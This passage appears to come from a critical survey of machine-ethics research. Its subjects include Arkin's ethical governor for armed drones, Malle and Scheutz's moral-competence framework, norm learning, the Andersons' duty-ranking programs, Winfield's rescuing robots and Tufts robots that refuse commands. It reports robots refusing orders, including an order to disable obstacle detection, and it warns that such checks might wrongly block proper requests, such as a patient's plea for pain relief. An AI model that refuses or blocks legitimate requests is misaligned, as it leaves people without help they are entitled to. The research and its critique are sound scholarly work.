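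The group based this mission on a real event in 2006, when the American military declined to bomb a gathering of Taliban at a funeral. The software's output matched the military's decision. This is a reasonable check that the rule works, but it doesn't show that a robot would do better than soldiers.

In the other mission, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy itself, and the rules of engagement required attacks on enemy convoys, so the governor searched for a way to use proportionate force. It rejected positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital, which the law protects, or the apartment building, where the harm would be too great for a target of this importance. It then found a position that spared both buildings and approved the bomb,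 although the attack might still kill the people in the taxi.

The governor worked as designed, because the laws of war tolerate some civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend. The robot would give a family in the taxi no more protection than the law and the table of limits do. The weakness in the search may also matter, because a missile might have spared the taxi. By the group's figures, it would have endangered people within 20 feet instead of 2,000. The search did not need to test a missile, because the bomb was already within the limit.

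### Telling fighters from civilians

The governor depends on the robot identifying its target correctly. If the robot mistakes mourners for soldiers, the governor will apply every later test to the wrong facts. If the robot fails to recognize a cemetery, the governor will not apply the prohibition, and the attack may go ahead. The simulations could not test this because the group had defined everything in the simulated world.

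Arkin and his colleagues stated the assumption and conceded that identification this good was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected robots to become better at it than people eventually, because robots would have more kinds of sensor, faster processing and data from many vantage points at once. This is plausible for finding a tank at night, but less convincing for working out whether a man carrying a rifle is a fighter, a guard or a farmer, since more data about his appearance may not settle the question.

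In his 2017 interview with Weng, Arkin said he did not think anyone could encode all the laws of war. He proposed using the robots only in narrow missions with a few relevant rules, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper. He also ruled out learning during a mission, because the robot might begin to classify more things as targets. He added that the prototype was a proof of concept and that he never meant armies to field it. Narrow missions reduce the number of rules a robot needs, but they don't always make targets easier to identify. Clearing a building is a doubtful example because families may be hiding inside.

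Software in 2026 is much better at finding people, vehicles and weapons in images than it was when Arkin built the governor. That helps where the object itself is the target, as with a tank or a missile launcher. A person's status under the laws of war is harder to determine, because it can depend on what the person is doing. A fighter who drops his weapon and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target, although he looks almost the same as before. Progress in recognising objects is therefore only weak evidence that a robot could make this distinction in battle. In a chapter published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin judged that ethical autonomy might be usable on the battlefield in "a decade or two", which would be between 2027 and 2037.

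### The ethical adaptor

A robot that follows its rules may still cause unpredicted deaths. Arkin and his student Patrick Ulam designed the ethical adaptor for this situation. It keeps a running total that they call guilt, and takes weapons away from the robot as the total rises. They stress that the robot feels nothing and that "guilt" is only the name of a variable. They chose guilt because, in people, it attaches to a particular act and tends to change later behavior.

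After each attack, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. The adaptor compares this with the damage that the governor predicted. If the real damage is significantly worse, it calculates an amount of guilt with a formula adapted from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck:

guilt = a × (β − θ)

Here β is the seriousness of the event, θ is a threshold set for the robot at the start of the mission, and a is a factor that depends on how important the mission is. To get β, the adaptor multiplies each kind of harm by a weight and adds the results. Civilian deaths have a weight of 1. For each step by which the prediction was too low, civilian deaths beyond what military necessity allows have a weight of 50, and excess damage to buildings has a weight of 25. The death of anyone on the robot's own side has an infinite weight, so it disarms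 the robot at once.

In the demonstration, an unmanned helicopter bombed an enemy unit and expected to harm no civilians or buildings. Troops on the ground then found two dead civilians, and the robot saw that it had badly damaged a building nearby. Both kinds of harm were one step worse than predicted. The mission was of medium importance, so a was 0.75. The published sum leaves out θ, and nobody on the robot's side had died:

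guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

Each class of weapon has its own limit, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. The total of 57.75 was above the limit for bombs, so the adaptor disabled them. The helicopter attacked its next target with missiles and again killed more civilians than it had predicted. The total then reached the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled every weapon, though the helicopter could still carry out reconnaissance.

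The total cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. An operator who does this must explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an outside review. Otherwise the robot stays disarmed until the mission is over and people have examined what happened. Arkin and colleagues intended that examination to produce new prohibitions for later missions, but they had not yet built this part.

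The two deaths contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and nearly all the rest comes from the error in the prediction. A death that the governor had predicted and accepted would add at most 0.75 points on the same mission, so it would take 134 such deaths to disarm the robot completely. The total therefore mainly measures how wrong the robot's predictions have been, which is useful to know about a weapon but quite different from what people mean by guilt.

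The factor a is 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same bombing would produce 77, 57.75 or 38.5 points. Two such bombings would take the robot past 100 points on a mission of low or medium importance, but only to 77 on a highly important one, where it might still be armed. Arkin's group defends the scale by arguing that more damage is acceptable when more is at stake. But the weights of 50 and 25 already apply only to harm beyond what military necessity allows. The adaptor therefore allows for importance twice, and it is slowest to disarm the robot on the missions where the governor also permits the most damage.

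Arkin and colleagues reply that all the numbers were arbitrary placeholders, which later work could replace through simulation or learning. They add that the adaptor can only make the robot less destructive as a mission goes on, which they think is better than having no adaptor. Both points are fair, but different numbers would not remove the double allowance, and the adaptor works only if someone discovers the harm. In the demonstration, troops happened to be close enough to find the bodies.

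The group had no usable model of compassion, but argued that a robot shows compassion anyway if it follows the laws of war, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. It seems more accurate to call this obedience to laws that compassionate people wrote. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to add compassion, empathy and remorse to robots that care for children or the elderly.

### The responsibility advisor

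The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that it would be unjust to blame anyone for a war crime by a fully autonomous robot. Arkin's answer was to have named people accept responsibility before the robot sets out. The responsibility advisor is the part of the system that makes them do so, and it works in five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, military number and date of last training, and the advisor checks that this person is authorised.
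2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The advisor presents the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, with related cases from the news. The operator must accept each one.
4. It presents any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types his or her name to take final responsibility.

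The advisor also handles overrides during the mission. One person can stop the robot from firing at any time, without giving a reason. It takes two people, ideally the operator and a superior, to make it fire against the governor's decision. The advisor shows them each rule they would break and asks them to confirm they understand it. It then notifies higher authorities and military lawyers. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against overrides that make the robot fire and suggest it might be wiser to leave them out, so that the system could err only by not firing.

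They combine the governor's setting and the operator's override with the logical function "exclusive or", which means that an override reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's decision | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Robot can fire |
| Fire | No | Robot can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Robot cannot fire |

This could go wrong if an override stayed in force while the situation changed. Suppose an operator stops an attack that the governor has approved, and the target then moves next to a hospital. The governor's decision changes to "do not fire", which the override would now reverse into permission to fire. The requirement for a second person might prevent this, but a separate command that always means "stop" would be safer.

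To test the advisor, an experimenter played a new user and tried to set up two missions. One was the cemetery case, and the other came from video of an American helicopter crew who shot three men planting a bomb and then received an order to kill the one who was wounded. In both cases the advisor displayed the relevant rules. Arkin and colleagues planned further experiments on whether such advice leads people to follow the laws of war more closely. This question is important because people often click through warnings without reading them. A typed name makes it easier to find someone to blame afterwards, but it does not show that this person could have foreseen what the robot would do.

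### A governor for health care

Arkin later adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can stiffen the facial muscles, so a patient who is upset or grateful looks blank. Caregivers may misread this, and the relationship can suffer. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin (2015) designed a robot that sits with the patient and caregiver and steps in when their conversation threatens either person's dignity.

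The military governor only has to allow or block an action that a controller proposes. The health-care version watches people and has to choose something to do, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules. There are six, and the robot steps in if:

- the patient shouts
- the patient repeatedly uses foul language
- the patient interrupts the caregiver
- the patient stays silent for too long
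- the patient leaves the seat before the session ends
- either person is in danger

Each rule depends on something a machine can measure. To detect shouting, the robot records the patient's average volume in the first few minutes and checks whether the voice later stays well above it. If it does, the robot turns its head to the patient and says something like "Let's calm down now." The robot avoids repeating a response that has not worked.

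After a specialist in occupational therapy for Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules, Shim and Arkin gave safety priority over everything else, made the robot take account of the patient's medical history, and reworded its remarks to avoid blaming the patient. In *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim, Arkin and Pettinati (2017) put the system on a humanoid robot, recorded it intervening in staged conversations, and interviewed people aged 60 or older about whether its responses were appropriate.

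The rules are harder to defend than the mechanism. The robot is meant to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver, but five of the six rules apply only to the patient's behavior. A caregiver who shouts at a patient, swears or keeps interrupting would not trigger any of those. The rules about anger came partly from a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse, which may explain why they are written as though the patient is the likely source of trouble. The rule about silence is also risky, because Parkinson's disease often weakens the voice, so the robot may respond to this symptom as though the patient had withdrawn from the conversation.

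## What is moral competence, according to Malle and Scheutz?

Malle and Scheutz use the term "moral competence" for the set of capacities that people expect of one another in moral life. Whereas Arkin started from the laws of war and asked how software could enforce them, Malle and Scheutz asked what people would expect of a social robot, their term for any robot that works with people, looks after them or helps them. They claim only that their framework captures what ordinary people look for, not "true" moral competence.

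### From four components to five elements

In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), Malle and Scheutz list four components of moral competence. Their 2015 paper, *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, separates the language of morality from the norms themselves, which makes five. In *Learning How to Behave* (2019), they sort the same five into two constituents and three activities.

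| 2014 | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Norms, and the language and concepts to communicate about them | A system of norms | Moral norms (constituent) |
| (part of the above) | A moral vocabulary | Moral vocabulary (constituent) |
| Moral cognition and affect | Moral cognition and affect | Moral judgment (activity) |
| Moral decision making and action | Moral decision making and action | Moral action (activity) |
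| Moral communication | Moral communication | Moral communication (activity) |

Some of this is relabelling, but the role of vocabulary changed. In 2015 an agent needed moral words even to represent norms and reason about them, but by 2019 it needed them mainly to communicate, which allows for a robot that judges and acts without words. The name of the third element also no longer included "affect", meaning emotion and feeling. Norms remained the foundation, because a judgment, decision or message counts as moral only if it relies on them.

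### Competence without agency

Many writers have asked whether a robot could be a moral agent. Their criteria include a body, consciousness, a soul and free will, and Malle and Scheutz think these raise more questions than they answer. They also object that the usual definitions combine the ability to make decisions, a grasp of norms, and the qualities that justify blaming an agent. A robot could have one of these without the others, so Malle and Scheutz prefer to examine each separately.

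On this view, moral competence can be partial. A robot might judge other people's conduct without making moral decisions of its own, or do both without being able to explain itself. Young children are also partially competent, since they notice many violations before they can reliably apply norms when planning their own actions. How much competence a robot needs also depends on its job. People might trust a robot to work as a security monitor if it recognises violations fairly well, but they would expect more of one that makes decisions alone.

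Malle and Scheutz still give agency a role. They predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations and subject to blame, if it seems to have a system of norms and at least one other element of moral competence. Even as a prediction about people's reactions, this threshold looks low. Norms and a vocabulary would be enough, and a program that recites a hospital's code of conduct has something like both.

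### What a machine would need in order to have norms

On this account, human norms have three properties. They are specific to a context, which people recognise from cues such as the place, the time of day, and who is present in what role. People also update them constantly, for example when they move abroad and see what the locals expect and punish. Finally, norms form a flexible hierarchy, in which concrete rules, such as not eating with one's fingers, put broader principles into practice, and those principles serve values such as respect. The ranking shifts with the situation, so a nurse who would normally knock and wait will walk straight in if she hears a patient fall.

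Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, turned this into a specification. They define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that others do. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference because nobody demands it of others. An agent complies with a norm only if it follows the instruction because the community does and expects it to. A robot that stops at the end of a queue because its sensors detect an obstacle is therefore not complying with the queueing norm.

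They give each norm a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means forbidden, 0.5 optional and 1 required. Values in between express weaker demands, such as "frowned upon" or "suggested". An interval around the number represents how widely people follow the norm. A single scale can mislead because an average of 0.5 can mean either that nobody cares about an action or that half the community thinks it is required and half thinks it is forbidden. Only the width of the interval could distinguish the two cases.

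A machine with norms of this kind would have to:

- distinguish requirements, which create goals, from permissions, which leave existing goals in place, and prohibitions, which stop the pursuit of a goal
- recognise its context and activate the norms that belong to it
- estimate how many people follow each norm, starting from a value the designer supplies and correcting it by watching and asking
- estimate how strongly people demand it, from their warnings and from how harshly they react to violations
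- resolve conflicts by breaking the weaker norm when it must break one
- organise its norms in a network, probably with the strongest or most widely shared at the centre

Checking every possible action against every norm would take a robot far too long. Malle and colleagues suggest that it first compare its goal with the short list of things required of it in that context, and ask a person if nothing matches. In 2019 they thought no machine could recognise the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what in which role. Models that describe whole scenes in words have since weakened that objection.

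Learning the norms is harder than storing them, because each source of evidence has gaps. People seldom state norms outright. Watching them reveals little about prohibitions, since someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing visible. Watching also doesn't distinguish norms from desires. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm. One clue is that waiting inconveniences the person and benefits others. Disapproval is clear evidence of a prohibition, but the robot first has to see someone break it or break it itself.

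Existing learning algorithms used little of this evidence. A robot that inferred the rules of a classroom from everyone's behaviour might conclude that the teacher was breaking them. Most such systems also learned only how to behave, so they could not state a norm or notice that two norms conflicted. Malle and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid approach, as Allen did, in which designers supply a starting set of norms and the robot revises it through instruction, observation and advice. They accept that some people will try to corrupt the robot, as users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but trust the rest of the community to correct it. That may work in a busy hospital, but a robot in one patient's home has few other people around to correct it.

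### Learning norms from people who disagree

Scheutz, Malle and their colleagues built a method for learning norms from people's uncertain reports. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) collected the data by showing 100 people photographs of everyday scenes, such as a library and a jogging path. Each person had a minute per picture to type what one is allowed, not allowed, or supposed to do there.

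Another 360 people then judged 14 actions for each scene, seven of them common answers for that scene and seven common answers for other scenes. For permissions, people accepted 97.2% of the scene's own actions and 66.1% of those from other scenes. In the library, the figures were 99% and 43%. People evidently agree closely on what is allowed in a particular place, and they don't assume the same actions are allowed everywhere else.

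The algorithm gives each norm an interval from α to β. The lower number, α, is how far the evidence supports the norm, and β is how far the evidence leaves it uncontradicted. Both come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence that can also represent having no evidence at all. For complete yes-or-no answers, the procedure amounts to this:

1. Set every norm to [0, 1], which means complete ignorance.
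2. Take one person's answer about whether an action is permitted. Yes counts as [1, 1] and no as [0, 0].
3. Mix it with what the agent already believes: new α = p₁ × old α + p₂ × α from the answer, and the same for β. The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1.
4. Repeat with the next person.

If each new answer has a weight of 0.1, the interval is [0.1, 1] after one yes, [0.19, 1] after a second yes, and about [0.17, 0.9] if the third answer is no. The interval narrows as answers accumulate, and its centre moves towards the share of people who said yes.

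In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle tested this on two simulated agents that move from a library into a boardroom. One always knows which room it is in. The other is unsure near the doorway, so it counts what it observes there towards both rooms.

| Permission | People who said yes | Agent sure of the room | Agent unsure at the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
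| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1.0 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking in the library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |

The first agent learned different norms for the same action in different rooms, which was the main aim. The second agent's result for talking in the library is more worrying, because its interval is narrower than the first agent's but excludes the true figure of 42%. Mixing up the rooms gave it more evidence for each, so it became more confident and less accurate. Sarathy and colleagues predicted this and suggest that such an agent could find its mistakes by comparing its intervals with human figures.

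They also attribute the remaining uncertainty to people's imperfect agreement, but their results don't support this. Every interval the first agent learned from data is between 0.36 and 0.38 wide, whether people were unanimous or split. The width depends on how many answers the agent has received and how it weights them, and only the centre reflects how far people agree. A robot would therefore be wrong to treat a narrow interval as a sign of consensus. The test also covered only permissions, and the "observations" were answers to questions about photographs.

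### The words for right and wrong

Moral vocabulary is the least developed element. Malle told Brown University in 2014 that the team had searched thesauruses, lists of basic English and everyday conversation for moral words, and was working out how the words form a hierarchy. Malle and Scheutz sort them into three families: words for norms and for people's qualities, words for violations and violators, and words for what happens afterwards, such as blaming, excusing and forgiving. A robot could use these words to learn as well as to talk. People largely agree on which terms express stronger demands, so a carer who tells a robot that something is "frowned upon" also tells it roughly how strong the norm is.

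### The theory of blame

It is fairly easy to recognise that something bad has happened. Blame is harder, because it concerns the person who did it. Malle had developed a theory of blame with the psychologists Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe, and he and Scheutz wanted to make it precise enough for a computer. On this theory, someone who notices a violation asks:

1. Did this person cause it?
2. Was it intentional?
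3. If it was, what were the person's reasons, and do they justify it?
4. If it was not, should the person have prevented it, and could they have?

Malle and Scheutz illustrate this with Sharon, a woman who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people judge from this description alone that she did it intentionally. If they then learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, they know her reason for taking it, which settles that the act was intentional and therefore stealing. If they learn instead that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, the act was unintentional. A competent robot should disapprove more of the theft, even though the shop loses a shirt in both cases.

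Sharon's need shows that she meant to take the shirt, which makes blame more likely, but it may also justify taking it, which could reduce the blame. A robot that considered only whether she acted intentionally would judge her too harshly. Forgetting does not fully excuse her, because one can still ask whether she should have checked what she was wearing.

For a first version, Malle and Scheutz propose that software look for verbal clues such as "needed" and "forgot". This works for sentences written to be clear. In a real shop, a thief could also say "I forgot", and the robot would have to decide whether to believe it.

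Psychologists disagree about what emotion does in moral judgment. It may simply mark an event as important, prompt people to look for a cause, or bias them towards finding someone to blame. Since people can make moral judgments without much emotion, Malle and Scheutz conclude that a robot can too, provided it responds to the right information. But they think people would expect the robot to show some concern, and could be upset if it calmly announced that a man "deserves a significant amount of blame" for hitting a child.

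### Decisions without free will or felt empathy

Noticing that an action would break a norm does not tell a robot what to do instead. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz shows how simple fixes fail. If designers give a robot a list of forbidden actions, it may end up doing nothing, which can also be wrong. If they tell it to choose the best permissible action, it has nothing to choose when every option is impermissible. If they have it maximise a single score that combines moral and practical costs, it might leave a badly wounded person waiting for help because carrying them would use too much energy. Giving life far more weight than battery power would fix that example. Scheutz's more serious worry is that the robot usually won't have the numbers or the time to calculate the score, which resembles Allen's objection to utilitarian calculation.

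Malle and Scheutz instead want a robot to choose in a way that people would recognise as reasoned. The robot represents the problem and its options, looks for relevant information, weighs values and probabilities, and chooses an action that it can still revise. Norms guide and limit the choice, but otherwise it resembles any other decision.

Some sceptics reply that real choice requires free will, in the sense that nothing fixes the outcome beforehand. Malle and Scheutz answer that most ordinary people take free will to mean the ability to choose and to act on the choice without much obstruction. A robot that uses its knowledge to pursue its goals has that ability, and people do blame robots in experiments. They add that the robot must be able to take blame into account next time, because the purpose of blame is to teach. This is a good account of when people will treat a robot as having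 chosen, but it does not refute a sceptic who thinks they are wrong to do so.

Malle and Scheutz treat empathy similarly. The theologian Michael LaChat argued that a moral robot must be able to feel the pain of others. But a person who feels someone's pain and hurts them anyway has still acted badly, so the feeling cannot be enough. They argue that the important thing is to take others' pain into account and try to reduce it. If a robot did this by careful reasoning, few people would deny that it was acting morally. It would still have to show that it cares, by giving people its attention, putting their needs first and helping them.

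In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle had written that a robot modelled on human behaviour would need to be capable of empathy. The two positions are compatible if empathy means detecting suffering and giving it weight, with or without a feeling. But the argument leaves out that feeling makes another person's pain hard for people to ignore, whereas a robot will overlook any pain that its sensors don't detect or its weights don't include.

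### Why a robot must be able to explain itself

Malle and Scheutz hold that the most important social function of morality is to let people regulate one another's behaviour, which requires communication. A robot may have to object to what someone is doing, but people will probably see it as low in status and resent its criticism. It should therefore know when to keep quiet, but still object when safety is at stake. Robots that refuse commands especially need this skill.

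A robot must also explain its own conduct. According to the theory of blame, the explanation people want depends on whether the violation was intentional. If it was, they want reasons that justify it, and if it was an accident, they want causes that excuse it and some account of whether the robot could have prevented it. The robot therefore has to keep track of which results it planned.

### The five elements at the bedside

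In the pain-medication case, the norm of relieving pain and the rule about permission both apply, so the robot has to compare their strength. In one of the conflict-resolution algorithms that Malle and colleagues cite, the penalty for breaking a norm increases with the norm's strength and the length of the violation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the penalty is 10 points for giving the drug without permission and 2 points for each hour the patient is left in severe pain. The robot should then wait if it expects to reach the supervisor within five hours, and otherwise give the drug. Such a robot could therefore treat a brief loss of connection differently from a long one. With morphine, the risk of an overdose could outweigh both penalties.

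The robot's vocabulary would let it recognise that the patient is begging, not making a request, and distinguish "forbidden" from "not yet approved". Its moral judgment would apply to the supervisor too. Since the supervisor did not mean to be out of reach, the robot would consider whether he or she should and could have arranged a backup.

Before choosing, the robot would look for other options, as Allen's hybrid robot would. Then it has to explain its choice. Giving the drug is intentional, so the robot owes the supervisor a justification, not an excuse. The broken connection explains why it had no permission, but the reason for giving the drug has to be that the pain was severe and the drug was safe. Withholding the drug is also intentional, so the robot owes the patient a reason, preferably in a tone that shows concern.

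A robot with only some of the five elements could still be useful here. If it could judge the situation but not decide what to do, it might sound an alarm. If it decided well but could not explain itself, the patient would be left in pain with no explanation. Even with all five, the robot's choice would depend on how strong its norms were, which the community determines in this framework.

### Is a list of capacities a moral agent?

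In *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, the philosopher Schmiljun (2019) agrees that robots need moral competence but objects to treating it as a set of components, because this makes judgment, action and communication sound like parts that a designer can swap or leave out. He prefers the psychologist Georg Lind's definition of moral competence as the ability to resolve conflicts on the basis of moral principles, through deliberation and discussion instead of violence and deceit. Lind distinguishes this competence from moral orientation, the principles a person prefers to act on, and treats both as aspects of moral behaviour. Schmiljun argues that Malle and Scheutz have concentrated on competence and that a moral robot needs both.

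The objection about parts is weaker than it looks, because the framework's elements are not freely separable. Judgment, action and communication all require norms, so a designer cannot remove the norms and keep the rest. But children and some patients have certain moral capacities without others, which suggests that the divisions are real.

A more general form of the objection is that no list of capacities adds up to a moral agent. Malle and Scheutz can accept this, since they separated competence from agency so that researchers could work on competence without first settling the question of agency. The philosophers Behdadi and Munthe similarly recommend asking how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, instead of debating what moral agency requires. This is a reasonable way to proceed with the engineering, but it leaves open who should be held responsible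 for a fatal dose.

Schmiljun's point about orientation is harder to answer. A robot with ranked norms prefers some principles to others, but it takes the ranking from its designers and its community, so it can pick up their prejudices. A nurse whose colleagues habitually doubt some patients' pain can come to think they are wrong. The robot's hierarchy includes values such as fairness, which might conflict with that habit, but Malle and Scheutz do not explain how the robot would use fairness to overrule the people it learns from.

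## Which ethical robots have been built and tested?

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had put moral principles into physical robots: Michael and Susan Anderson's medication-reminding robot and Winfield's own. They described other work, including that of Arkin's group, as theoretical or simulated. Their count arguably misses a robot at Tufts University that refuses improper commands. Researchers tested all three robots in small, simple settings. Other researchers have tried to prove that such a machine chooses as its designers intended, or to train machines that learn within moral limits.

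### Learning to rank duties from ethicists' verdicts

The Andersons, a computer scientist and a philosopher, wanted to build a machine that follows Ross's prima facie duties. Ross gave no procedure for ranking these duties, so they had a program work out the ranking from cases that ethicists had already judged. They began with two advisory programs. Jeremy adds up pleasure and pain as Bentham proposed, and W.D. scores actions against Ross's duties. *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?* (Luthra, 2018) classes Jeremy as top-down and W.D. as a hybrid.

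MedEthEx, which Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described in 2006, advises on one kind of dilemma, in which a health worker must either accept a competent adult patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Given a description of the case, the program scores both options on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

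Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The scores would be roughly:

| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Do good | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +2 | −3 |

Adding the scores favours trying again, by 3 points to −2. But the ethicists judged that the worker should accept the refusal, because the decision is fully the patient's own. The program therefore uses inductive logic programming, which learns explicit rules from examples, instead of adding the scores. It finds a rule about the differences that fits every verdict it has received.

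The program learned to try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or lose a large benefit. If the same patient refused the antibiotic out of an irrational fear of medicines, accepting would score only +1 for autonomy. The difference in autonomy scores between trying again and accepting would shrink from −3 to −2, and the program would advise trying again.

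With three possible levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, there are 18 possible cases. The program learned its rule from four of them and gave the right answer in the other 14. This is impressive for so little training, although the rule is simple enough for a doctor to memorise in a minute. People still have to do the scoring, which is the difficult part because two doctors might disagree about whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully autonomous.

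The Andersons then used the same approach for a robot that reminds a patient to take medication, which they demonstrated on a small humanoid called Nao. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. The robot uses these figures to recalculate the duty scores as time passes. If the patient refuses, it can accept this, remind the patient later, or notify the doctor. It notifies the doctor only when the patient is about to be harmed or to lose a considerable benefit. The robot therefore responds differently to a missed painkiller than to a missed heart drug, without a separate rule for each.

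GenEth extends the method to other dilemmas. An ethicist describes cases, names the morally relevant features, and indicates which action is preferable. The program then derives a principle. If two cases contradict each other, the ethicist has to add a feature that distinguishes them or change a verdict. The Andersons tested GenEth's principles with an ethical Turing test. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that a system passes this test if its choices are similar enough to an ethicist's. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains, and they agreed with GenEth on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, so the result is not fully independent. The test also used cases that people had already described in terms of duties, whereas a robot at a bedside would have to produce that description itself.

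### A robot that simulates its next action

Winfield's robot doesn't learn any duties. It predicts what will happen if it takes each of its possible actions, and then picks one by a fixed rule. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the part that makes the predictions a "consequence engine". They illustrate it with a robot and a person who are both heading towards a hole in the ground. Each outcome gets a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

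| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it would move ahead right, causing a minor collision to prevent a fatal fall.

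Winfield and his colleagues tested this with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One had the consequence engine, and another played the human and could not detect the hole. The hole was virtual, and a motion-tracking system gave the ethical robot the hole's position and the other robot's position and direction. Twice a second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible actions, each for ten seconds ahead. Instead of using the simple danger scores, the working version gave each action points for bringing the robot closer to its goal, and more points for bringing it closer to a robot in danger.

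There were three trials. When the ethical robot was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When a second robot headed for the hole, the ethical robot left its path, cut in front and made the other robot swerve, and this also worked every time. In the third trial, two robots headed for the hole at once. In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2014) gives the results of the 33 runs:

| Robots rescued | Runs | Share |
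|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The ethical robot had time to rescue at least one, but it sometimes started towards one, detected danger to the other after half a second, turned round, and reached neither. Winfield calls this dithering. The successes were partly luck, because small differences in when and where the robots started sometimes led the engine to detect one danger before the other.

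Winfield chose not to program a rule for deciding whom to save, partly because he thought ethicists should set it. This seems to confuse two problems. Ethicists may well be the right people to decide who deserves rescue more, but the robot failed because it kept changing its choice. Tossing a coin and sticking to the result would probably have saved one robot in most of those 14 runs, and ethicists are unlikely to prefer saving none.

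The second trial's perfect record also depended on the "human" being a robot programmed to avoid obstacles. A person might step around the robot and carry on into the hole. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) extended the idea by adding an "Ethical Layer" to make a humanoid robot follow Asimov's laws. In four experiments, the robot kept a second humanoid, again standing in for a person, from harm. Reversing the rule in such a layer would produce a robot that seeks out harm.

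### Refusing an improper command

Winfield's robot acts without orders, whereas a robot in a home or hospital will mostly act on what people tell it to do. In 2015, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz at Tufts described a robot that checks a spoken command before obeying it. It goes through five questions:

1. Do I know how to do this?
2. Am I physically able to do it?
3. Can I do it now, given my other goals?
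4. Does my role oblige me to do it for this person?
5. Would doing it break any norm?

If the answer to any question is unfavourable, the robot refuses and gives the reason. Each question has its own kind of reason, so a person can tell whether to wait, ask someone with more authority, or give up the idea.

In one demonstration, a person told a small humanoid on a table to walk forward. The robot detected the edge and refused because walking on would be unsafe. When the person promised to catch it, the robot walked off the edge and the person caught it. In another, the robot refused to walk into an obstacle, and the person told it to switch off its obstacle detection. The robot also refused that order because the person was not authorised to give it.

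The checks make the robot harder to misuse, but they depend heavily on what it believes about the speaker. The robot accepted the speaker's promise to catch it without question, so a liar could have let it fall. The demonstrations also don't show how often the robot would wrongly refuse a proper command, which matters a great deal if the person giving the command needs help.

The order of the questions can also matter, as it does in Arkin's governor. Patients have no authority to order morphine, so if a patient in severe pain asked for it, a care robot using these checks might stop at the fourth question and never consider the pain.

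### What a proof covers

A few demonstrations can't show what a robot will do in every situation. Louise Dennis, a computer scientist then at the University of Liverpool, and her colleagues have therefore used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise requirement. Their main tool is a model checker, which checks whether the requirement holds in every way the program can run.

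In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the consequence engine in a form that a model checker could handle. They replaced the real arena with a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move, and two simulated humans each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that no human ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. What they could prove was a conditional statement: if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human will not fall in. ("Believes" here only means that the program has stored the fact.)

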